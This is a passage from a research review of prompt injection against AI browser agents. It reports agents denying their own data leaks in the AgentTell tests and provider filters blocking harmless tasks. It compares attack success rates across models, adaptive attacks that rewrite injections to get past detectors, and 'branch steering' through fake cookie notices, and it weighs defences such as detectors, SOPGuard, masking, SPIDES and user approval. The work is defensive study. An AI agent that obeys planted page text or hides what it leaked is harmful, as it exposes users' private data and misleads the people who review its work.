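Page format affects both agents and the summarising models that Khodayari and colleagues tested. Liao and colleagues found that giving agents an accessibility tree could reduce successful attacks, but could also make them worse at the user's task. In Saban's small test with images, agents attempted the harmful act in one of 30 runs when the attack text was in a pop-up, and in five of 20 when it was part of the page's content.

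*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that attacks diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. It also reports that small changes to the interface or context often doubled the success rate.

Attacks in the RedTeamCUA tests succeeded less often when the user gave specific instructions, and when the task left less for the agent to decide. This is some of the most direct evidence that delegation itself adds risk, since the model and the attacker's goal can stay the same while the user leaves more decisions to the agent.

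### Injections collected from a working agent

Most of these tests use text that researchers wrote for them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from planted text that a browser agent had come across while working for its users. Perplexity, the maker of Comet, led the project and published it in October 2026. The dataset contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page that contains an injection and a clean copy of it. In 32,187 pairs, the injections come from live websites. The other 6,488 pairs come from BrowseSafe, Perplexity's earlier collection.

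The team gathered pages that the agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. It kept every page that an automatic classifier had flagged, about 603,000 in all, and added up to 3,000 a day that matched one of 25 suspicious patterns. Then it narrowed them down:

| Step | Pages from live websites remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect suspicious pages | 1,152,315 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
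| Keep pages with at least four of six votes from three AI models | 58,036 |
| Replace private details and real names | 48,092 |
| Confirm that the injection appears in all four page formats | 33,561 |
| Run final checks | 32,187 |

The team left the injections unchanged and used AI models to rewrite the sensitive parts of the surrounding pages. People checked about a tenth of the rewritten pages. Every page exists as HTML, Markdown (a plain-text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

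The 58,036 pages are 5.3% of only those that already looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent meets an attack. The attacks in the collection may also be easier to resist than those on the real web, because the voting would have removed any injection that most of the models failed to recognise, and those are presumably the most likely to fool a model.

Attackers' goals appear far more hostile in BrowseSafe++ than in Common Crawl, where Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any attempts to steal information. Of the 38,675 injections in BrowseSafe++, 6,887 aim to take data and 16,707 aim to make the agent do something unauthorised. The difference may be partly due to where the agent goes, since the collection includes thousands of shared documents and more than a thousand emails, which a public archive mostly misses. Some of the injections probably came from people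 testing the agent rather than from criminals, but the labels don't distinguish between them.

The injections also changed during the year. In the first three quarters of 2026, the team found 133 combinations of method, position and goal that it hadn't seen before, so a collection frozen at the end of 2025 would include none of them.

### When the attack can change

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks from the collection. Each agent worked in a closed environment with invented files, messages and private data, and the team decided in advance what would count as a successful attack. The first attempt used the original injection unchanged. If that failed, an automated system revised the text in response to the agent's behaviour and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total. The team counted a task as compromised if any attempt succeeded.

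| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Goal: change files, messages or other data | Goal: change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
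| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The last two columns divide up the results after as many as 64 attempts.

All seven models look fairly safe against the original injections, and Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5. Against the revised injections, Kimi K2 has the worst result and Sonnet 5 the best. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than any other model, but the revised ones still succeeded in about two-thirds of its tasks. A low attack success rate on fixed text is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can adapt. The adaptive attack in SOPBench supports the same conclusion.

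Most of the successes didn't need 64 attempts. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, attacks had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks by the eighth attempt.

The test gives the attacker unusually good conditions. The environment reset after every failure, and the attacking system received feedback on what had gone wrong. An attacker who plants a comment on a public website often can't see which agents read it or why they ignored it. The adapted rates are therefore best read as success rates for a determined attacker with repeated access to the agent, and the original rates as those for existing text left in place.

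The team tested the newest models in its study (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) only on the original text, without adaptive attacks. For these models, it used a looser definition of success that counted any move towards the planted instruction. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra followed the injection on at least 1.59% of pages, Fable 5.1 on at least 12.66% and Opus 5.5 on at least 15.83%. These are minimums because they include only pages that the model also recognised as attacks in a separate test.

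Those figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table. The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was at least 19.74% by the looser standard but only 2.05% when the attacker had to reach the full goal. The tests also used different selections of pages, and in the looser one the model was told not to pause for confirmation. Those figures do show that the newest models still sometimes take steps toward an attacker's goal. The study didn't measure how often an adaptive attack would succeed against them.

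Changing models wouldn't have protected the user on every task. Attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), even though the system had adapted the text to each model separately. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and about nine in ten of these were among the 284, which suggests that something about those tasks makes them hard to defend.

### Wrong answers and unwanted actions

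An attacker who only wants to change a model's answer can target either an assistant or an agent, but one who wants to change a file, send a message or alter an account needs a model that can act. The last two columns of the table therefore roughly reflect the difference between assisted and autonomous browsing.

For Sonnet 5, attacks on the answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, about five times as often as attacks that had to change something (7.90%). For GPT-5.5, they succeeded nearly three times as often. The models may have been more careful before acting, or the actions may have been harder to complete. Either way, someone who used one of these models only to summarise pages would still be exposed to the kind of attack that worked most often. The harm would depend on whether the person noticed the bad answer and what they did with it. The study by Li and colleagues suggests that few people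 would notice.

An agent's user is exposed both to attacks that produce bad answers and to attacks that trigger unwanted actions. A 7.90% chance of an unwanted action can matter more than a 40.57% chance of a bad answer, because the action may have sent a private document before the user sees anything. With Kimi K2 or DeepSeek V3.1, attacks that trigger unwanted actions succeed more than 90% of the time.

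Users may not be able to tell from the quality of the agent's work that an attack has succeeded. In a further run with a detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, attacks still changed something in 194 tasks, and the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of those.

The comparison between the columns has limits. All seven models worked as agents with tools, and the team never tested them in a side panel that could only display text. The columns also cover different tasks. The published percentages imply that the attack aimed to alter the answer in about 700 tasks and to change something in 291, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Some altered answers would presumably only annoy the user, because disrupting the task is the second most common attack goal in the whole collection.

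### Tests by outsiders and governments

Perplexity sells a browser agent and trained its own detector on the BrowseSafe++ pages, so results from other testers are a useful check. Dziemian and colleagues describe the closest thing to a government test, a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Staff from the institute and from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested.

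In one competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eight scenarios involved an agent using a screen, mouse and keyboard, while the others covered coding and software tools. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, information that real attackers usually lack. The researchers therefore call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Although these conditions favored the attackers, the 0.5% average includes every failed experiment and every beginner's attempt, so a skilled attacker could do considerably better. The researchers note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

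Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It warns that such models may remain vulnerable to newer and more complex attacks. The low rate is progress against known attacks, but the BrowseSafe++ results show that a 1% rate can rise quickly once the text changes.

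Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, found an even lower success rate. Saban rewrote techniques from earlier papers by hand and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks. None of the 140 attacks counted in the results succeeded, though the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A simple automated attacker with five attempts per case also failed every time, but Saban describes it as the weakest attacker of its type.

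The zero success rate also applies only to browsing. When Saban used the same two models as coding agents and planted the text in instruction files they had loaded, some attacks worked in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have trained these models specifically against attacks placed in web pages. A browser agent that also opens downloaded files or loads extra instructions may therefore be less safe than its browsing score suggests.

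High published success rates are hard to confirm, partly because some of the tests can no longer be repeated exactly. Saban reviewed six earlier papers and found that in four of them, the developer had since withdrawn the main model and the researchers hadn't released the exact attack text.

DTap-Bench, the collection of tests that Chen, Liu and colleagues built at several American universities and the company Virtue AI, gives much higher rates. It covers 14 kinds of work, and these are the browser results for attacks by an outsider:

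| Agent software | Model | Attack success | User's task completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 88.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 55.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 27.6% | 56.9% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.7% | 83.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% | 25.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 77.1% |
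| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2% | 97.2% |

DTap-Bench prepared its attacks against one agent, kept those that worked and replayed them unchanged on all the others. Every agent therefore faced the same attacks, but these were selected because they had already worked, unlike the original injections in BrowseSafe++. DTap-Bench also planted text in the descriptions of an agent's tools, which agents tended to trust more than page or message content.

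The table gives little evidence that useful agents have to be vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both completed nearly all of the users' tasks, yet attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often against Gemini. But the two models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the gap. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw reduced the attack success rate from 46.7% to 35.6% across all 14 kinds of work, though it made little difference in the browser tests.

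### How a small rate adds up

A rate below 1% sounds reassuring for one page, but an agent may meet planted text more than once. Suppose each hostile exposure has the same probability *p* of success and the exposures are independent. The agent resists one exposure with probability 1 − *p*, and resists all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore:

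1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With GPT-5.5's rate of 0.49% on the original injections, 100 hostile exposures give 1 − 0.9951¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Success rate per exposure | After 10 exposures | After 100 exposures | Exposures needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49% (GPT-5.5) | 4.8% | 38.8% | 142 |
| 2.05% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 18.7% | 87.4% | 34 |
| 4.00% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 33.5% | 98.3% | 17 |

The first row is based on five successes in 1,024 tasks. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.14%, which would put the figure for 100 exposures between 15% and 68%.

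The formula applies to each injection an agent encounters, not each page it opens. At the frequency Khodayari's team found in Common Crawl, an agent opening 50 random pages a day would take about 680 years to encounter 100 injections. An agent that reads a mailbox could encounter that many much sooner, because anyone who knows the address can send it messages.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the 0.49% came from five texts that always work on GPT-5.5 and 1,019 that never do, an agent that read 100 different texts from the collection would still have roughly a 39% chance of meeting one that works. But if it read a single text 100 times, the chance would stay at 0.49%, because every reading would have the same result.

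The adaptive results show that the formula can underestimate or overestimate attack success. For 64 independent attempts at Kimi K2's original rate, it predicts success on about 32% of tasks, but the revised attacks reached 95.41% because later attempts were better than the first. For Sonnet 5, it predicts 73%, but the attacks reached only 30.66% because many tasks withstood every version. An agent's interaction history can also make exposures dependent on each other, since text from one page may still be in the record when the agent reads the next.

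Different users' risks are also linked, because many people run the same model. If an attacker sends one text to 1,000 agents running the same model, a 0.49% success rate means about five successes on average. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would usually get close to that number. But if a text either works on the model or doesn't, about one text in 200 would succeed against all 1,000 agents, and the rest would fail against all of them.

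## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to ignore planted text, or by screening pages before the model reads them. Some attacks will still get through, so developers can also limit which accounts a fooled agent can reach and where it can send what it has read. These limits give firmer protection than training or screening, but they also make the agent less useful than those defences do.

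### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model on examples in which text from a web page conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for following the user. The aim is to teach the model to put the developer's and the user's instructions above anything it reads while it works. The training needs no help from websites and doesn't interrupt the user, so developers can combine it with any other defence.

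Newer models ignore most of the planted text already on the web, as the low success rates of unrevised injections show. It's hard to say how much of this comes from training, because the tests compare finished models that differ in many other ways. A written warning in the agent's instructions may also help a little. BrowserOS, whose standing instructions tell the model to watch for prompt injection, leaked data in more than 80% of runs for 21 of the 50 site combinations in SOPBench, compared with 32 for the older SeeAct using the same model. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger safeguards, such as this warning, may explain the difference.

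A model that can recognise an attack may still follow its instructions. Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ study gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests. In one, the model had to detect whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it had to carry out a user's task on the page, with tools for actions such as sending email. The models followed the planted text in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model flagged the page in the detection test.

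The study's accuracy figures imply that the models flagged about 78% of attacked pages on average, so they flagged pages that fooled them nearly as often as pages that didn't. The comparison is rough because the models differ widely, but it suggests that the ability to spot an attack does little to protect a model working on another task. The task instructions probably made the attacks more likely to succeed by telling the model to finish every step without pausing for confirmation.

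GPT-5.5 flagged the injection but still followed it on only 1.97% of pages, about a tenth of the rate for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, however, resisted revised attacks better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking models, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

A cautious model or service may also refuse harmless work. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 56 browsing tasks with no attack in them. The provider's safety filters blocked some runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 because the material included login details or phishing messages. With no other defence in place, Opus 5.5 completed about 58% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 91%. The filters are separate from the model's training and may not explain the whole gap, but the user's task goes unfinished whether a filter or the model itself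 stops the agent at a suspicious email.

### Screening pages before the agent reads them

A detector is a separate model that checks each page for injections before the agent reads it. If it flags a page, the agent's software can replace the page with a notice and let the agent continue.

Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Ordinary pages are full of harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text, so a detector trained on unrelated attacked and clean pages might pick up the wrong differences, such as topic or layout. They therefore trained on two copies of each page, one with the injection and one without. The training penalised the detector for misjudging either copy and for failing to score the attacked copy well above the clean one. In use, the text detector scores a page in short overlapping stretches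 and keeps the highest score, so an injection counts the same wherever it is on the page.

The table compares the text detector with leading models on HTML pages. F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detection rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | Attacks detected, approximately | True alarms if one page in 1,000 is hostile |
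|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on pages it agreed to judge | 90.44 | 6.53% | 90% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 99% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 80% | 1.9% |

Most of the leading models caught about as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, but they flagged far more harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged fewer harmless pages than those models but missed a fifth of the attacks. Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18.23% of the clean pages and 41.99% of those containing attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard is also cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading models.

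The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the other models had only a written policy. Its results are also better on HTML than on other formats. Its false-positive rate was 7.40% on Markdown, 5.77% on accessibility trees and 6.08% on screenshots, so an agent that reads pages in one of those formats would get several times as many false alarms as one that reads HTML.

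### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the pages in that test contained an attack. Attacks are far rarer on the real web, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

Suppose an agent opens 100,000 pages, and one in 1,000 is hostile. BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 hostile pages. At a false-positive rate of 1.35%, it would also flag about 1,349 of the 99,900 harmless pages. About 7% of its roughly 1,447 alarms would be correct.

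In general, if *p* is the share of pages that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When hostile pages are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which cut the false-positive rate on HTML to 0.83% and still caught about 97% of attacks. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, about a tenth of the alarms at this stricter threshold would be true. At the much lower frequency that Khodayari's team found in Common Crawl, about one alarm in 1,700 would be true at the standard threshold.

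Perplexity's own records also suggest that most alarms are false. The classifier already running in its browser agent flagged about 603,000 of the pages collected for BrowseSafe++, but a later vote by AI models confirmed only 58,036 pages in the whole collection. The vote therefore confirmed at most about a tenth of the classifier's alarms.

An alarm that is correct 7% of the time is still informative, because the flagged page is about 70 times as likely to be hostile as a page picked at random. An agent that opens 50 pages a day would lose access to about five harmless ones a week through false alarms. This hardly matters if they are search results with many alternatives, but it matters a lot if one of them is the ticket seller the traveller asked for.

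### What gets past a detector

Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on the posts, messages and forms in SOPBench, and on real clean pages of the same kinds. None had both a low miss rate and a low false-positive rate. WebSentinel missed almost no attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages, depending on the site. Perplexity's earlier detector, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages. Nobody has published the same test for BrowseSafe-Guard, but BrowseSafe's results give reason to expect that it would detect less than 98% of attacks on unfamiliar pages.

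An attacker can also rewrite the text until the detector lets it through. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated their adaptive attack on the same 1,024 tasks.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
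| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, when the goal is to change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Within 64 attempts, when the goal is to alter the answer | 98.00% | 91.29% |
| User's task completed when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections and cut the success of those injections by about two-thirds. It mostly delayed a persistent attacker. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 848 used a page that it had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though it had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

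With the detector in place, the agent could no longer complete about one in 15 ordinary tasks. The detector protected least against altered answers, which are the main danger for someone who uses the model only as an assistant.

### Keeping logins out of the agent's reach

Planted text can't make an agent read the user's email if the agent isn't signed in to the mailbox. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser, or a minimal one, that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This blocks two of the firm's four data flows, because private data can't enter the conversation and the agent can't change the user's own browsing. The attack that silently signed a user in to the attacker's account would no longer affect the browser the user types into.

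This defence limits what the agent can reach, so its protection doesn't depend on how often the model follows planted text. It leaves the other two flows open, so a page can still mislead the agent, and the agent can still send out whatever is already in the conversation.

This restriction rules out many tasks, so Trail of Bits suggests letting the user sign in again inside the separate browser when a task needs it. That adds a step and brings back part of the risk. For example, once the agent is in the user's Instagram account, a stranger's message and the user's private messages are on the same site, so isolating sites from each other can't keep those messages apart.

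It can also be hard to tell which accounts an agent can access. Zverev and colleagues point out that a session may begin when the agent submits a password, when a site accepts confirmation from a separate sign-in service, or when related sites share cookies. Signing in to one site may therefore give the agent access to others. In their defence, the user lists the sites they trust, and the software treats the user as possibly signed in to any of them instead of tracking sessions.

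Developers can also restrict an agent's tools instead of its logins. Trail of Bits proposes separate tools for separate services, such as one that only handles Gmail, though a product might need dozens and would be little use on an unfamiliar site. Vardanyan similarly argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable when an agent has full access to someone's bank, email and company systems, and that developers should therefore build specialised agents whose limits are written in code.

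*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google limits its AI agent in Chrome. The agent can keep using the user's logins but can get data only from sites related to the task. Chrome hides unrelated sites' embedded pages from the agent, and a separate model that never sees web content checks each action. These limits may not have covered every case in early 2026, when Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read an embedded page from another site.

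### How SOPGuard follows the data

A developer who wants to give an agent access to private accounts can instead control where the agent sends the data it finds there. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, restores a version of the same-origin policy for the agent. It would apply, for example, if the traveller from Leeds asked the agent to find a booking confirmation in their email and request a refund on the railway's site.

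When the agent reads the email, SOPGuard labels the text with the webmail site's origin and stores it in a database kept alongside the agent's interaction history. The database doesn't change what the user sees.

The agent then drafts a sentence for the refund form in its own words. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which stored items the sentence draws on, and gives the sentence all of their labels. A sentence based on the email and a page from the railway's site is labelled with both origins. Any text derived from that sentence gets its labels in the same way, so even a summary of a summary keeps the labels of its original sources.

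Just before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, as the webmail label does here, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows a pop-up naming the two origins. The traveller can then approve or deny the transfer.

A cruder system could label every sentence with every site the agent has visited. It would need no judgement from the model, but it would raise an alarm almost every time the agent typed anything after visiting a second site. SOPGuard's selective labels avoid most of those alarms if the model identifies its sources correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with human-assigned labels, using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, and the researchers warn that SOPGuard may not suit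 weak models.

SOPGuard reduced violations in SOPBench to zero, both with planted text and with one page embedded in another. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The extra calls to the model also cost money, though the researchers don't report how much.

An attacker can try to mislead the labelling by planting text that makes the model name the attacker's page as the only source. In 100 test cases, this brought back a few violations, but only when the researchers optimised the text automatically, which took many more attempts than an ordinary attack. They accept that stronger attacks may exist.

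SOPGuard also checks only the text an agent types. In the AgentTell tests, agents revealed a subscription by clicking on a particular guide, which a check on typed text wouldn't detect.

### A stricter rule that needs no judgement

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler version of the same idea. The software keeps a list of the origins of everything in the conversation, counting each attached file as a separate origin, and the length of the list decides what the agent may do:

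- With no origins listed, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- With one origin listed, it can send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it can't send any, because the software can't tell which source influenced the model.

A program can count origins without using a model, so planted text can't affect the count. The rule is therefore harder to manipulate than SOPGuard's labelling, but it is also far more restrictive. The traveller's agent could buy a ticket from one named railway company, but it couldn't then check a second seller's price. Web searches return text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would count a search as several origins. Applied literally, the rule would prevent an agent that had searched for trains from opening any of the results.

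Trail of Bits presents the rule as a direction for research and hasn't published a test of it. The rule also does nothing against attacks within one site, such as the one on Instagram.

### Planning before reading

Another group of designs prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known one, CaMeL, in 2025. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model handles the untrusted data and can't alter the program. In AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools such as email and calendars, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, with only a modest loss of usefulness.

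Browsing is harder to plan because an agent usually has to see a page before it can choose what to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs made about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo, and about half their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks that includes browsing, leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, though some small open models improved by up to 19%.

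An attacker can't add a step to such a program, but can influence which branch it takes. In one demonstration, an advert that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to the attacker's website. The program already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent was following its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and expect any defence against it to work only some of the time.

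*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues for fixing the program in advance and having it use websites' programming interfaces instead of their screens. This prevents misread buttons, but Nikolić and colleagues object that this kind of design would require someone to build and maintain a reliable interface for every site.

Nikolić's team hides the parts of a page that strangers can write. On a shopping site, the agent sees the products and buttons, with a placeholder for each customer review. If it needs information from a review, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. These answers can't pass on an instruction to visit another website.

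On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, agents did about as well with this masking as without it, but the typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the original. On a working copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, they still solved most of the tasks they could solve before. The exceptions included questions that need an answer in words, such as what feature someone had requested. Agents could solve those tasks again when the user could approve the text first. None of the strengthened attacks from the WASP tests succeeded.

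### All three defences on the same tasks

SPIDES, the design by Zverev and colleagues, combines masking with rules about where data may go. Website operators mark which parts of a page they can vouch for and which sites may receive each piece of private data. The agent starts with untrusted and private text hidden. It can reveal either, but doing so restricts what it can do next. Once it has read a stranger's review, for instance, it needs the user's approval for any click on a trusted site, because the click might use the user's account. Once it has read a saved card number, it needs approval to send the number to an unauthorised site, even if planted text tells it to.

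The researchers tested SPIDES, SOPGuard and Nikolić's masking on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Twenty-two of the tasks required moving data between sites, so a defence that blocked every transfer would fail them. The ranges below cover the five models. Some are calculated from the paper's separate results for different kinds of task and attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
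|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67–86% |

These attack rates are much higher than those in ordinary tests because the researchers assumed the model had no resistance of its own. For 50 of the 56 attacks, the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's if the planted instruction reached the model. The table therefore shows how much each defence achieves by itself.

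SOPGuard's result here differs greatly from its zero on SOPBench because the attacks are different. SOPBench counts only private text that crosses from one site to another, which is what SOPGuard checks for. SOPGuard wasn't designed to stop some of the attacks here, which made the agent post account details in a public comment on the same site or take an unwanted action that involved no private text.

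Masking blocked all 50 attacks that used planted instructions, but it failed in 43% to 63% of runs of the other six attacks, which gave the agent false information to act on. An attacker can succeed without getting an instruction through if a wrong "yes" from the quarantined model makes the agent choose the wrong item.

SPIDES made most models somewhat less useful. GPT-5.6 Terra's completion rate, for example, fell from about 88% to 77%. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, because the masking hid some of the material that had triggered the provider's filters. The estimated cost per task rose from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

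The zero also depends on websites labelling their content, which they don't yet do in the way SPIDES needs. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as safe and public, so it wouldn't protect against an instruction planted in an unlabelled comment on a trusted forum. Nikolić's team showed that a model could add the labels automatically, using only a page's structure so that planted text couldn't influence it. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Even correct labels identify recipients only by site, so SPIDES may not stop an agent from sending a private message to the wrong person on the same service.

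SPIDES issued an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who approves every harmless request and refuses every request that an attacker has influenced.

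## Does asking the person for approval restore the safety of assisted browsing?

People approve many requests they should refuse, and the request often comes after the agent has read or sent something that matters. If people answered as well as the ideal user in the SPIDES tests, an agent that paused before every risky step might be about as safe as assisted browsing. A payment confirmation gives the person back control of the payment, but in assisted browsing the person also controls which pages to open and what to type into them.

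### Four points at which a person can step in

| Type of approval | What the person sees | What the agent has read or sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The proposed steps, usually in the agent's words | The request and perhaps the open page, but none of the pages still to come |
| Approving each sensitive action | The next step, such as a payment | Every earlier page, and everything typed into those pages |
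| Watching live | Pages and clicks as they happen | Everything up to the moment the person stops the agent |
| Reviewing afterwards | The result, with a summary or activity log | Everything |

Asking the person to approve a plan can prevent the most harm because the agent hasn't acted yet, but the plan can't show what the agent will find. The traveller from Leeds might approve a search of three ticket sellers without knowing that one site carries a hostile review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command.

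People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. But a programmer may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people spot danger. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an 82% approval rate for plans among users of another coding tool, and research in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

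Some products require the user to watch the agent live on certain sites. OpenAI's Operator did this for email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Tang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by comparing people who supervised an agent with people who browsed alone. The supervisors avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often than people browsing alone, four equally often and two less often. They avoided harmful defaults 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those browsing alone.

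Part of that improvement came from people ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the trick but left the task unfinished. Supervisors also noticed less of the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said "I did not even see other ones". The groups were small, and none of the pages contained planted instructions.

Constantly watching an agent also uses up the time it is supposed to save. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster with checks scheduled during the task than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the scheduled checks. The method relies on redoing the faulty step, which can fix a wrong hotel booking but can't take back private data already sent to a stranger.

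A review afterwards has the same limit. The traveller can ask for a refund or change a password, but can't take back an address that has been shared. People may also be overconfident in their reviews. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a display designed to help people find errors in agents' activity records increased their confidence more than their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people using a coding agent were similarly confident across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. Someone who reads only the agent's closing report has even less reliable information, since agents in the AgentTell tests sometimes denied their leaks.

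### What a payment confirmation would miss

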